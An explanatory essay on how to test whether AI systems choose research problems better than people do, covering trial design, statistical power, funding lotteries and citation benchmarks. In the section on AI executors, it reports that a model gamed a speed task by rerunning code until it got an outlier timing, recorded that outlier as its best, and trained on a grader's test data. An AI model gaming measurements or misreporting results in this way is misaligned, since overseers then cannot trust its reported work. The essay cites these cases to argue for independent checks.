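# How to test whether an AI system chooses research problems better than people do

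## What a claim of superhuman research taste says

Research taste is the ability to judge which problems and experiments are worth pursuing before anyone knows their results. Scientists distinguish it from technical skill, since two people may both run studies properly while one of them more often chooses studies that turn out to matter. In the last few years the phrase has become common in AI research too. AI systems now write code and carry out experiments well enough that people have begun to ask whether they can also choose what to work on, and whether they choose better than people do.

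A real project shows the kind of decision involved. A group used reinforcement learning to train small language models to answer biomedical questions by searching research papers. The larger model beat a standard method, which looks up relevant passages and answers from them, by 14.5 points on the group's own questions and 9.3 points on an established benchmark. One possible next step is to give the model tools that scientists use, such as ones for following citations and checking how reliable a source is. Another is to let human specialists approve, revise or redirect the model's decisions. Both are sensible, but a group with one team can try only one of them for now. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, presented these two options to eight language models.

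Picking between them is problem choice, the part of research taste that settles on a question or direction. A research direction here means a problem and a broad approach to it, before the work is done. If the group picks the citation tools, it then has to decide whether to test citation-following alone or together with the reliability checks, which questions to test it on, how many repeat training runs to do, and how to interpret a two-point gain. These decisions are part of experiment choice, which means designing, selecting and interpreting experiments once the problem is fixed.

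Other writers make nearly the same distinction. *TastyBench* (Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) separates strategic taste, which is choosing what problem to work on, from tactical taste, which is choosing how to work on it. It counts noticing that an odd result deserves investigation as strategic, which seems right, since an anomaly pursued far enough becomes a new problem. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) also includes judging what to read. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) uses the narrower-sounding term "experiment selection" for research taste as a whole.

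Separating tactical taste (designing experiments) from strategic taste (choosing problems) matters because evidence about one may not carry over to the other. A researcher finds out within hours or days whether an experiment was well designed, but may need years to find out whether the problem was worth it, and so gets much less feedback on choosing problems. *TastyBench* lists how closely the two kinds of taste go together as an open question.

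### Why people want the claim tested

Forecasts of AI-driven research depend heavily on taste. In their forecast supporting the scenario *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Lifland reason that once AI systems do all the coding, a laboratory runs short of hardware and time for experiments, so progress depends on picking better ones. Taste then multiplies the value of compute, so getting twice as much out of each experiment is equivalent to having twice the machines. They asked eight friends who work or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster a company made up of its best people would go than one made up of its median people. The median answer was 6.25 times, and they attribute a factor of 3.25 to experiment selection. Their estimate of the headroom above the best humans, a thousandfold or more, is a judgement rather than a measurement.

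*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes the successor to that forecast, which gives taste an even larger role. The model compares how much more value a project gets per experiment as its AI systems improve with how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If the improvement in taste outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas, each doubling of AI capability can come faster than the last, even without more compute or better coding. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, put their own measured rate of improvement into this model, and the share of simulations with this acceleration rose from 51% to 88%. They had measured only experiment choice, so they had to assume that problem choice improves at the same rate.

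Laboratories have a more immediate reason to care, since they must decide whether to let an AI system set part of their research agenda. A mistake in that decision is easy to miss because a team can spend months on a mediocre project and still produce a respectable paper, while the better project is never carried out.

Four things make the claim hard to test. A direction's value often becomes clear only years after the choice. Luck plays a large part, so good choices can fail and poor ones can succeed. Confounders, which are factors other than the choice, such as a better team, also affect the outcome. Finally, there is no record of what the rejected direction would have yielded. For example, a group that builds citation tools does not learn what human oversight would have done for its model. Kokotajlo and Lifland suggest that the same shortage of ground truth may also make it hard to train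 AI systems in research judgement.

### Six things to fix in advance

"The system has superhuman research taste" is true on some readings and false on others, and its defenders can switch between them as evidence comes in. To prevent that, anyone making the claim has to specify six things beforehand: which decisions it covers, where the options come from, who or what the system is compared with, how value is measured, over what period, and who or what carries out the research and on what budget.

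Anyone claiming superhuman research taste needs to specify the field, the type of decision and the rule for which occasions count. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal test of whether Anthropic's model Claude could pick a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real research sessions. These next steps are presumably mostly choices of experiment, and the difficult points are a selected sample of those choices. A system could do well on this test and still be useless for planning next year's research programme.

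The system may pick research directions from a list or write its own. A shared list isolates judgement, because the system and the people it is compared with see the same options. But if ten proposals are about equally good, even excellent taste will do no better than chance, and whoever wrote the list has already done some of the judging. Letting both sides write their own directions is closer to what research leaders do, but it mixes judgement with invention and with skill at writing proposals. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, asked models for complete proposals for studies of American politics. Trehan and Chopra offer models two options, and leave to future work whether models show the same leanings when they write freely.

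The comparator is the person or group whose choices the test compares with the system's, such as the median researcher, the best expert available, a panel, or an expert using AI. If the factor of 3.25 is roughly right, a system could have twice the taste of the median researcher and still fall well short of the best. Even "superhuman" can mean only equal to the best human, as in the AI Futures Model, which calls an AI a "Superhuman AI Researcher" when its taste matches that of the top human researcher. For a decision about delegation, the fair comparator is usually an expert using AI, since that is who would otherwise decide. Without a human comparator, it is hard to say what score would indicate superhuman ability. *TastyBench* has no human baseline, so it uses the score that one model reached when it could read the papers' own introductions and methods instead.

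People disagree most about value. A company may want more capable models for the same compute, a safety team may want fewer dangerous failures, and a university department may want an explanation of something. Hall and Myers had their graders judge separately how convincingly a design would answer its question and how much people would learn from the answer. They doubt whether the quality of a question is a real quantity in a field like theirs. In Anthropic's benchmark TASTE (2026), AI safety researchers also scored research proposals separately on the high-level idea and the approach, plus an overall score. Test designers must also state whether they are measuring average value or counting hits, which are research directions whose long-term value passes a threshold fixed in advance.

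A claim of superhuman research taste needs a horizon, which is the date at which the value of the chosen research is measured. Without one, nobody could prove the claim wrong. *TastyBench* tracked papers' citations over their first 15 months, and notes that this measure favours improvements that other researchers can quickly reuse. A research direction that requires two years of building a dataset could look worthless at 15 months and excellent after ten years.

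The executor is whoever carries out the chosen direction, human or AI. In the biomedical example, the option with human oversight needs specialists who will give up their afternoons. A human team at a hospital could arrange that, but an AI agent with one GPU and no access to people could not, so the better choice may depend on the executor. Jaffe and Sherburn state that their main figure holds only relative to their tasks, compute budget, the one AI coder that implements every experiment, and the skill of their human experts.

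### The quantity to estimate

With those six things settled, the claim comes down to one number. Write V(d) for the value, at the chosen horizon, of carrying out direction d with the chosen executor and budget. Then

Δ = mean of [ V(AI's choice) − V(comparator's choice) ]

where the mean runs over all the decisions that the claim covers, and the executor and budget are the same on both sides. To claim better taste is to claim that Δ is above zero, or above whatever margin would justify the trouble of switching.

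When the system and the researcher choose the same direction, the difference is zero, so Δ equals the share of decisions on which they disagree multiplied by the average difference on those decisions. If they disagree a quarter of the time, and the system's picks are worth 20 points more on average when they do, Δ is 5 points per decision. An organisation might reasonably care more about the 20-point difference, because it can keep the researcher in charge and closely examine only the disagreements.

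Δ measures the average difference in value between the system's picks and the researcher's, not how often the system's pick is better. Suppose every pick the researcher makes is worth 5, while nine in ten of the system's picks are worth nothing and the tenth is worth 100. The researcher wins nine comparisons out of ten, but the system's picks are worth more on average, 10 against 5. To the extent that a few big successes account for most of the value of research, a test that records only which choice was better, and not by how much, can rank the two in the wrong order.

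### From slogan to testable sentence

Suppose somebody in the biomedical search group says that AI now has better research taste than its scientists. Here is a version that could turn out false:

> When a group that builds AI search tools for biomedical papers chooses its next project from a list of ten written directions, the system's pick is worth more on average than that of the group's most senior researcher, who has ordinary AI tools to help. Two engineers of similar experience carry out each pick in six months with 2,000 GPU-hours. Three years after the choice, outside specialists rate how much each result has improved the answers that biomedical scientists get, without knowing who made each pick.

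The numbers are invented, but each specifies something the slogan left out. "Its scientists" is replaced by one senior researcher with AI tools, the person who would otherwise make the decision. Choosing from a list keeps the ability to come up with problems out of the comparison. Three years is a compromise between what the group wants to know and how long it can wait.

The sentence is also a much narrower claim than "superhuman research taste." It leaves open whether the system can find problems that nobody put on a list, whether it would do as well in chemistry, and what happens to directions that need a decade. Small changes to the test could also change the result. The system might lose if it were compared with the best researcher in the field instead of the group's own senior member. If AI agents replaced the engineers, the human-oversight option would probably drop out for both sides,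 and the remaining choices might be too similar for taste to make a difference.

### Taste as a profile of preferences

All of this assumes that V exists and that good taste means getting more of it. Trehan and Chopra instead treat taste as a profile of preferences that they can describe, and they decline to rate any model's taste as high or low.

The study used 19 machine-learning papers that appeared between December 2025 and February 2026, after the stated training cutoffs of the models tested. A language model extracted each paper's goal, its hypotheses with their results, and the directions its authors recommended for future work. Each pair contained one of these directions and an alternative taken from the future work recommended in a similar paper. An AI judge had to find the alternative distinct and plausible, and the researchers then reviewed the queries by hand, which left 80 pairs.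 Each model saw every pair twice, with the options in opposite orders, so it could choose the authors' direction both times, choose the alternative both times (a "stable divergence"), or change its answer with the order.

A model choosing at random would take the authors' direction both times in 25% of pairs. The eight models did so in 45.0% to 67.5% of pairs, and chose the alternative both times in 15.0% to 36.2%. These disagreements with the authors do not look like noise, because four or more models chose the alternative both times on 24 of the 80 pairs, and on average between two thirds and four fifths of the disagreements remained after each rewording of the prompt. The models were also not just matching words. The authors' option resembled the project description more closely in 80% of pairs, so always choosing the closer match would have produced more agreement with the authors than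 any model showed.

In 55 of the 169 divergences, the choice was between a proposal about infrastructure or data and one about methods, and models departed from the authors in both directions. In another 35, models tended to choose scaling up and generalising where the authors had chosen a method or an application. Trehan and Chopra warn that these counts don't account for how often each swap was possible.

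A model's choice of research problem can change with the question it is asked. In one case, a project had built a team of AI agents as a scientific assistant, and the system sent each task to the right agent 90% of the time. When asked what the project should do next, Claude Opus 4.5 chose to make the agents more dependable on long, repetitive tasks, reasoning that a 90% success rate per step gives only about a 35% chance of getting through ten steps. When asked what the researchers themselves would choose, it answered that they would improve the software that coordinates the agents. It predicted their choice correctly, but that does not make its first answer wrong.

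Trehan and Chopra concede in general that the alternatives in their pairs "could genuinely be better". People also disagree with the authors' choices. In a pilot with ten participants, 61% of the 95 answers that named an option were for the authors' direction. In Evans (2026), *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, 6,749 scientists rated AI-generated ideas derived from their own papers. They gave higher ratings to ideas that resembled their own, and social scientists tolerated more risk than life scientists did. Some of what is considered good judgement in a field is evidently a preference for a certain kind of work.

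The preference view describes well how choosers differ, although 80 pairs from one discipline and models from around the end of 2025 are weak evidence for any particular profile. It also reveals a limit of every test that scores agreement with human choices. A system that agreed with the authors on every pair would have a Δ of zero against them, so perfect agreement can show at most that the system matches them.

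The preference view is less convincing as a reason to give up on scores. Two groups may want different amounts of risk without either being mistaken, but a funder who backs one of them gets only that group's results, and one group's results may be worth far more than the other's by the funder's own standard. A profile predicts where a system and a researcher will disagree, but whether to follow the system in those cases depends on outcomes. The preference view does establish that V has to be somebody's. "Better taste" means better by a stated standard, and someone who claims it without stating the standard may only be reporting that they and the system like the same things.

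### The direct test and its substitutes

In the direct test, which follows from the definition of Δ, the system and the comparator face the same decisions, equivalent executors carry out both choices on equal budgets, and the results are compared at the horizon. This means paying for twice the research and waiting years.

The cheaper methods all measure a proxy for a direction's long-term value. A tester can count the citations that published directions went on to collect, though citations don't measure value directly. Experts can rank proposals before anyone carries them out, but their rankings are opinions about the outcome. A tester can also replay the past by giving the system only what the literature contained at some earlier date, or only what a project team knew when it made a recorded decision, and seeing what it would have chosen. Replays avoid the wait for results but can't show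 how directions that nobody took would have turned out. Small pilot experiments produce real results within days, but their time and budget are so limited that they mostly test the choice of experiments.

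## Testing by outcomes: random assignment, sample size and delay

The direct test is a randomized trial, like those used in medicine. Doctors testing a drug assign it at random, because patients who choose to take it differ in too many other ways from patients who don't. A fair test of problem choice takes some research directions from the AI system and some from the comparator, and assigns them at random to the researchers who carry them out.

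### Running the trial

1. At each decision, the system and the comparator get the same information, including the budget, and each choose a direction without seeing the other's choice.
2. An organiser enters both choices in a sealed register, together with the horizon and the scoring rule, before anyone starts work.
3. An editor puts both choices into plans of the same length and layout, so that style does not give away the source.
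4. If the two choices differ, the organiser assigns the plans to executors at random and does not tell them where the plans came from.
5. Every executor gets the same money, compute and time, and may change experimental details but not the central idea.
6. At the horizon, assessors who don't know the source score every project, including those that the executors abandoned.

A good editor can turn a vague idea into a workable one, so whoever edits the plans should move and cut text but add no content. A plan that is still too vague to carry out should go forward that way and score badly.

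When the system and the comparator pick the same direction, nobody needs to carry it out, and the organiser only counts how often they agree.

### The confounders, and what deals with each

Random assignment gives every plan the same chance of being carried out by a strong engineer. Without it, a laboratory might give its new system's suggestions to its strongest engineers because they are the most curious about it. If the suggestions then did well, nobody could separate the system's judgement from the engineers' skill. Equal budgets prevent a similar bias in resources, which would otherwise tend to go to whichever side the laboratory already believes in.

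Attention is harder to deal with because it can make a prediction come true. The Research on Research Institute's *Largest study of its kind shows that the ‘Matthew effect’ in science* describes the institute's analysis of more than 100,000 applications to 14 funding programmes. At every funder, researchers who won early grants were more likely to win later ones. Science|Business, a research policy news service, reports that 26% of early winners won later grants, compared with 15% of those who had been turned down. Some of that gap must reflect merit, but much of it arose because winners applied more often afterwards. An early decision can therefore contribute to the later success that seems to confirm it was right.

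The choice of outcome can also change the conclusion. In *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, a statistical comparison of successful and unsuccessful applicants in the United Kingdom, an early award raised later research income by about 0.6 of a standard deviation but had no detectable effect on publications or citations. Anyone who judged the awards by income would have concluded that the funders chose well. In a trial of research taste, a direction known to be "the AI's pick" could attract collaborators and press coverage in the same way. The executors should therefore not know the source of a direction, and the register should stay sealed until the assessors have finished.

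Selective reporting is the confounder most likely to affect current claims about AI, since people hear about the striking cases. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos Preview reports that in the first weeks of internal use, several people claimed the model had independently made a major research contribution. Anthropic followed up each claim and found that the contribution was real but smaller than people had first thought, or of a different kind. In some of the apparent discoveries, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a human had specified. In other cases, the full timeline made it unclear who deserved the credit.

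Anthropic admits that following up only positive claims introduces selection bias. Claims picked for being impressive tend to look less impressive when checked, and nobody looked for contributions that staff had overlooked. The episode is good evidence against trusting anecdotes, but it can't show how much the model contributed. Estimating that would require listing the decisions before knowing how they turned out and then scoring all of them.

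### The nearest real trial

In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) came closer to this design than anyone else has. They took ideas from an earlier study in which human experts and an AI agent had each proposed new prompting techniques, or ways to word and structure instructions for a language model. They registered their hypotheses in advance and recruited researchers to carry out the ideas. Each researcher named some preferred topics and then received a random idea from those topics, without knowing whether a person or the agent had written it.

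The executors had three months to run the experiments and write a four-page paper. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the proposed method, and the organisers checked every change. Forty-three people finished, 19 with human ideas and 24 with AI ideas, and they worked for 103 hours on average. Fifty-eight experts wrote 181 reviews of the papers and code, also without knowing the source of the ideas. Different reviewers had already scored the ideas alone in the earlier study, so each idea had ratings on a scale of 1 to 10 from before and after execution.

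| Average score | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures before they were executed, but lower on all four afterwards. Their scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on every measure.

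The final ranking is much less certain than the drop. With each idea as one data point, none of the differences after execution is statistically significant. Counting all 181 reviews separately makes the human lead significant on most measures, but four reviews of the same project are not independent evidence about whether people or AI choose better ideas. Si and colleagues call the evidence mixed. With 19 projects in one group and 24 in the other, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.86 standard deviations, which is large.

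Ratings of the bare ideas poorly predicted how the projects would turn out. The correlation between overall scores before and after the projects were carried out was 0.16 for human ideas and −0.09 for AI ideas. For the excitement scores of AI ideas it was −0.32, so proposals rated more exciting tended, if anything, to lead to papers rated less exciting. These estimates are imprecise because the samples were small, but they show no sign of the strong positive correlation one would want before using ratings instead of results.

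Part of the explanation is that some AI ideas called for work that was not feasible on the budget. Six of the 24 AI ideas proposed evaluations by human participants, which the executors replaced with automatic scoring. None of the human ideas lost an evaluation this way. One AI idea called for a dataset that does not exist. But leaving out the six ideas did not change the result. Si and colleagues put more weight on what reviewers could see. Before execution, reviewers often assumed that the method would work and scored the idea accordingly. Afterwards, they could check whether it beat a simple baseline, and they noticed missing comparisons and high running costs. A more recent benchmark, *IdeaTaste*, fits this account. Experts reviewed unexecuted proposals blind, and the AI proposals trailed human papers most on expected success.

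The study provides little evidence about the research taste of current models, since its agent used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. Both sides also wrote their own ideas, so the test did not separate the ability to judge ideas from the ability to invent them. Its outcome was an expert's opinion of a short paper, given soon after the work ended. The study remains useful because it showed that people will faithfully carry out somebody else's randomly assigned idea. Reviewers gave the two groups almost the same scores for sticking to the original plan (6.48 and 6.42 out of 10) and identical scores for code quality.

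Group differences and dropout would both matter in a larger trial. Random assignment balances the groups only on average, and here the people with AI ideas knew their topics slightly better but worked fewer hours, 94 against 113. Of the 66 people who started, 23 did not finish. Nearly all left for personal reasons, but one dropped out because the idea was too vague, and Si and colleagues excluded that project. Excluding it is reasonable if the question is how good executed ideas are, but in a test of taste, picking an idea that nobody can carry out should count against whoever picked it.

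### How many directions it takes

A trial's power is its chance of detecting a difference that really exists. The figures below use 80% power and the usual two-sided 5% significance level. If the outcome is whether a direction is a hit, and the two hit rates are p₁ and p₂, the number of directions needed on each side is roughly

n = 7.85 × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where 7.85 comes from the chosen power and significance level. The squared difference at the bottom causes most of the trouble, since halving the gap roughly quadruples the trial.

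| True difference | Sample needed | Projects to carry out |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of the comparator's picks are hits, 7.5% of the system's | about 1,470 per side | 2,940 |
| 10% against 20% | about 196 per side | 392 |
| The system's pick wins 60% of matched pairs | about 194 pairs | 388 |

Raising the hit rate from 5% to 7.5% would produce 50% more hits, which any research organisation would welcome, but detecting that improvement takes almost 3,000 projects. Doubling the rate from 10% to 20% is much easier to detect, though it is a lot to expect from choosing better problems alone.

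Matched pairs help because both directions come from the same decision, so differences between fields and between groups cancel out. Assessors only have to judge which of the two projects turned out better, but the resulting win rate doesn't measure how much better. Pairs in which the system and the comparator chose the same direction add no information about which chooses better. If they disagree on a quarter of decisions, the organiser has to collect about 776 decisions to get 194 useful pairs, but pays for only the 388 projects in those pairs.

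Si and colleagues paid executors $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, or about $2,660 per project before compute, and reviews added about $210. At those rates, 392 projects would cost about $1.1 million and 2,940 would cost $8.4 million. The biomedical search example is much more expensive. Each direction needs two engineers for six months, so 388 directions would take 388 engineer-years. At an assumed $200,000 per engineer-year, that is about $78 million before compute.

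So far, each direction has counted as either a hit or a miss. Comparing average value instead takes a larger sample if a few very large successes make up most of the total. Each side needs about 15.7 × (standard deviation / difference in means)² directions. Suppose that 99 directions in 100 are worth 1 and the hundredth is worth 300. The mean is about 4 and the standard deviation about 30. If a system's picks were worth 25% more on average, with the same standard deviation, the trial would need about 14,000 directions on each side to detect the difference.

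A smaller trial would mostly measure luck. With 196 directions per side, each side would average about two of the big successes, but would have roughly a one in seven chance of getting none. One breakthrough more or less would decide the result. Analysts can reduce the influence of extreme values by counting hits or averaging logarithms, and often should, but this changes what the trial measures. Counting hits gives a discovery worth 300 the same credit as one that barely passes the threshold, so a system gets no credit for being unusually good at finding the more valuable kind.

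### What funding lotteries have shown

Research funders already award some grants at random, so part of this design has been tried in practice. In a partial lottery, reviewers reject the weak proposals, sometimes fund the clear winners, and choose among the rest by chance. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026) lists the Swiss National Science Foundation, the European Research Council and the Volkswagen Foundation among the many funders that have adopted one. Funders often do so to spare reviewers long arguments over small differences in quality. These lotteries show whether researchers will accept random selection and whether outcomes can be measured afterwards, though they don't compare an AI system's choices with people's.

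Researchers seem to accept selection by lottery. The British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports that applications for its small grants rose from about 600 to more than 1,100 a round after the lottery began, with around 60% passing the quality threshold. A pool of that size would be large enough for some of the trials above. The Academy has extended the trial from 2025 to 2028, partly because grants last up to two years and three years was too short to see what the research produced.

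New Zealand's Health Research Council began its funding lottery in 2013, and *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity* (Barnett, Blakely and colleagues, 2024) treated it as a randomised experiment, following 88 researchers for an average of 3.8 years. Winners published 0.95 times as many papers as non-winners (plausible range 0.67 to 1.39) and received 1.06 times as many citations (0.79 to 1.43). Funding could therefore have cut publications by a third or raised them by more than a third. The difference between funding and no funding is presumably bigger than the difference between two sensible research directions, so a trial of this size would be unlikely to detect whether an AI chooses problems better than people do.

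Austria's 1000 Ideas programme deliberately backs risky projects, with grants of up to €175,000. Vingre, Machado and colleagues (2026) analysed its lottery in *Process and Impact Evaluation of FWF's 1000 Ideas program*, but too few proposals had reached the draw to estimate its effect precisely, and longer-term impacts were not yet visible. The programme funds about 20 projects a year, so it would need almost two decades to fund 388. Vingre notes in an essay about the evaluation, *Funding high-risk research*, that citation outcomes varied significantly more than in the funder's conventional programmes. Such variation is desirable in a programme that takes risks, but it means that the programmes where good taste might matter most need the biggest samples.

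*Where next for partial randomisation of research funding?* (Stafford, Rombach and colleagues, 2023) works through a hypothetical trial for a British health research programme. The trial would test whether choosing studies by lottery instead of by committee improves the benefit to patients by 0.4 of a standard deviation, which the paper calls a moderate effect. Detecting an effect of that size with 90% power takes 264 funded studies. With a 20% success rate that means 1,320 applications, and at 180 suitable applications a year the funder would need 7.3 years to hand out the grants. The studies would then have to finish, regulators approve the treatments and hospitals adopt them, so the final data would arrive around year 17 at the earliest.

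Stafford and colleagues estimate that such a trial might cost only £1 million extra, because the funder would have paid for the research anyway. A funder testing an AI system could save money in the same way by tossing a coin for each disputed grant to choose between the system's pick and the panel's, instead of paying for both. It would lose the matched pairs and have to compare hit rates instead, but its research budget would stay the same.

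### How long value takes to show

Seventeen years sounds extreme, but for some research it would be too short. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, looked for papers that attracted little notice for years and then suddenly became influential. For each of 22 million papers they drew a straight line from its citations in the year of publication to its citations in its best year, and then measured how far the actual count fell below the line in each year:

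B = sum over the years up to the peak of (line − actual citations) / max(1, actual citations)

B is zero for a paper whose citations rise steadily and very high for one that goes uncited for forty years and then gets a sudden burst of citations. Each year without citations adds the full height of the line in that year to B.

Ke and colleagues found that delay in recognition varies continuously, with no natural boundary between ordinary papers and "sleeping beauties", which go largely unnoticed for years before being widely cited. Many of the extreme cases became influential more than 50 years after publication, often in a different discipline from their own. A statistics paper that Karl Pearson published in 1901 went largely unnoticed for over a century. Most papers have low values of B, the measure of delayed recognition, and nearly 90% were already well past their citation peak. A ten-year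 horizon would therefore be enough for the typical research direction, but it would miss some exceptional ones, which can make up much of the total value when values are very unequal.

Novel work also takes longer to become highly cited. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017) classified papers by whether they combined earlier literature in ways that nobody had tried before. According to VoxEU's summary, highly novel papers were more likely to be big hits from the fourth year after publication, but not before. Moderately novel papers were less likely than ordinary papers to be among the most cited when citations were counted over less than five years, and had a clear advantage only after at least nine.

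Nobel prizes give a rough idea of how long it takes to recognise the most important research. Peyton Rous found a virus that causes tumours in chickens in 1911 and received the prize in 1966. Peter Higgs predicted a new particle in 1964 and shared the prize in 2013, after experiments had found it. Recognition comes faster in some fields. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared the 2024 chemistry prize for AlphaFold2, a 2020 system that predicts protein structures. Specialists recognise important work before it wins a prize, so these gaps overstate how long a well-informed assessor would have to wait.

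Delay biases a comparison only if it affects one side more than the other, which may happen if one side prefers slower work. If an AI system tends to choose familiar directions and the human comparator chooses more novel ones, measuring outcomes after three years will favour the system, and waiting ten years or more could reverse the result. An organiser can check for this by having assessors rate how conventional each plan is before the work starts. A large gap between the two sides' ratings would be a good reason to distrust an early result in favour of the more conventional side.

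Waiting is also a problem because AI developers replace their models within months. Funders comparing lotteries with committees don't have this problem. A 17-year trial of Claude Mythos Preview that began when Anthropic described the model in April 2026 would end in 2043, when nobody would still be considering using that model to choose research problems. The trial could still show which early measures had predicted long-term value, but it would end too late to inform the decision that prompted it.

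### The same trial with AI executors

AI agents could now do much of the execution. Si and colleagues left this to future work in 2025 because coding agents were too unreliable, but agents have improved a lot since then. The TasteVal benchmark already uses an AI coder to implement every experiment.

The price of AI execution depends on the model and on how much compute the experiments use. Assuming a total of $500 for a project like those in the prompting study, 388 projects would cost $194,000, compared with about $1 million for human executors at the study's rates. The projects could run in parallel and finish in days instead of three months. Reviewing them would then be the bottleneck. At the study's rate of about four reviews per project and 52 minutes per review, 388 projects need about 1,400 hours of expert time, and the 2,940 projects for the small difference in hit rates need almost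 11,000. Judge models could do some of the reviewing, but they might favour the kind of project that AI systems tend to propose.

When execution takes few resources, the organiser can also carry out each direction several times to reduce the effect of luck in execution. Suppose that half the variation in outcomes comes from the directions themselves and half from how each attempt happens to go. Four attempts per direction would cut the total variance, and therefore the number of decisions needed, by 37.5%, but would multiply the number of runs by 2.5. This is worthwhile if disputed decisions are scarce and runs take few resources. But the organiser can't learn anything about directions that neither side chose by repeating runs, so repetition can't make up for having too few decisions.

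AI executors can also distort the results. When a user asked Claude Mythos Preview to make a program faster, it ran about 160 further experiments at the end, mostly repeating identical code to get a faster timing by chance. It recorded an outlier of 7.473 microseconds as a new best, although its own notes gave a stable median of about 7.58. In another test, Anthropic found that the model had located the grader's test data and trained on it. Someone other than the executor should therefore always make the final measurement, by running the finished code a fixed number of times on data the executor could not access.

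The executor should also come from a different model family than the system being tested, since a model may find plans like its own easier to follow. Even then, the result applies only to research that AI agents carry out.

The fields that stand to gain are those where the whole project happens on a computer and the result is quick to check: machine-learning methods that work at small scale, algorithms, simulations and the analysis of existing data. Outside testers gave Claude Mythos Preview a task of this kind, based on an unpublished machine-learning project, and it rediscovered four of the five main insights. They estimated that finding and implementing these would take an experienced engineer several days to a week. But they warned that the task was unusually suitable for AI because it was well defined and gave fast, clear feedback. A trial limited to such tasks would not show whether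 AI or people choose better when mistakes take longer to appear.

In mathematics, a computer can check a proof at once, but whether the theorem was worth proving depends on what other mathematicians later do with it. In machine learning, a method that works on a small model may still need a large and expensive training run before anyone knows whether it matters, and writing code faster doesn't provide the hardware for that run.

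In laboratory biology, medicine and field science, AI executors can shorten planning and analysis but little else. Mice still have to age, and patients still have to live with a treatment for years before anyone knows whether it helped. In the British health example, studies, approval and adoption by hospitals took up most of the time after the grants went out. AI executors don't speed up recognition either. Pearson's 1901 paper was complete when it appeared, and faster research assistance would not have made anyone need it sooner.

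## Scoring choices by later citations

The cheapest substitute for a trial uses research that other people have already finished. A tester picks two papers from the same field and around the same date, hides their citation counts, and asks the AI system which has more citations. Its score is the share of pairs it gets right. Matching by field and date removes two easy clues, since older papers have had longer to collect citations and papers in large fields have more potential readers.

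To interpret a system's score, the tester needs to know how random guessing and human researchers would score. Language models often pick whichever option comes first, so careful testers present each pair in both orders and give credit only if the system is right both times. A system that guesses at random then scores 25%, and one that always picks the first paper scores 0%. But a system that always picked the paper with the longer title would score about 50% if title length were unrelated to citations, so 50% is the safer figure for chance. To get a human score, the tester would have to give researchers the same pairs, which none of the three main tests did.

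### What models have scored

Mahajan and colleagues built *TastyBench* from 38 early-2024 papers on reinforcement learning for language models, each with at least 20 citations. They ranked the papers by citation velocity, the slope of a line fitted to each paper's citations over time. A language model rewrote each abstract as a project idea without the results, and other models then chose between the ideas in pairs. The score was the correlation between the ranking implied by those choices and the ranking by citation velocity.

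Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 did about equally badly, even when told in the prompt that only citation velocity mattered. Longer summaries of the methods, which were possible for 25 of the papers, didn't help much. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.525 when given the papers' introductions and methods to read, and that score stands in for a human baseline. Mahajan and colleagues concluded from the gap that these models did not have superhuman taste.

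That conclusion doesn't follow, because 0.525 measures how much extra information helps a model, not how well people do. If specialists who saw only the stripped-down ideas would score zero, a model scoring 0.2 would outperform them. The sample is also so small, at 38 papers, that a system with no ability could easily score anywhere from −0.3 to 0.3. Mahajan and colleagues suspect that citation velocity partly measures access to compute and author prestige, and they note that every paper in the sample had succeeded well enough to be published.

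Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Proof of Time*, gave models the titles, abstracts and author names of four papers from the same 2025 language-processing conference and asked them either to pick the most cited or to rank all four. The citations were counted in November 2025, less than a year after publication. In one version, models could also run code and search files listing the authors and citation counts of papers from 2021 to 2024. This raised accuracy on the citation tasks by about 10 points, though some of the gain may have come from looking up which authors were already well known. On a similar task about conference awards, the best model chose the right tier out of four for 33.6% of new papers, compared with 25% for random guessing.

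By far the largest test is SciJudgeBench, which Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*. They define a paper's potential impact as

I(p) = sum over all future years t of E[ c_t(p) ]

where c_t(p) is the number of new citations in year t and E is the expected value. In practice they had to use the actual count on one date, so even a perfect judge of potential impact would get some pairs wrong through luck.

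The training set contained 720,341 pairs of papers posted on arXiv up to 2024, 83% of them in physics. The two papers in a pair came from the same subfield and a similar date, and their citation counts differed by at least 8 and by at least 30%. The main test used 1,000 pairs of other papers, in which one paper had at least 32 more citations than the other and at least twice as many. The models received titles, abstracts and dates, but no author names. During training, a model wrote eight reasoned answers for each pair, and the correct ones were reinforced. The table gives accuracy with each pair shown in both orders, for two models from the open Qwen3 family before and after training.

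| Test | Pairs | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, papers up to 2024 | 1,000 | 58.1% → 77.3% | 69.7% → 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 904 | 64.7% → 80.9% | 71.7% → 83.1% |
| Peer-review scores | 611 | 65.3% → 79.4% | 76.8% → 88.5% |
| Online attention | 599 | 70.5% → 82.6% | 78.1% → 86.3% |
| Citations, biology preprints | 160 | 53.1% → 56.3% | 65.0% → 70.6% |

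GPT-5.4, which had no special training for the task, scored 81.6% on the main test. The test's 1,000 pairs are too few to distinguish that score from the larger trained model's.

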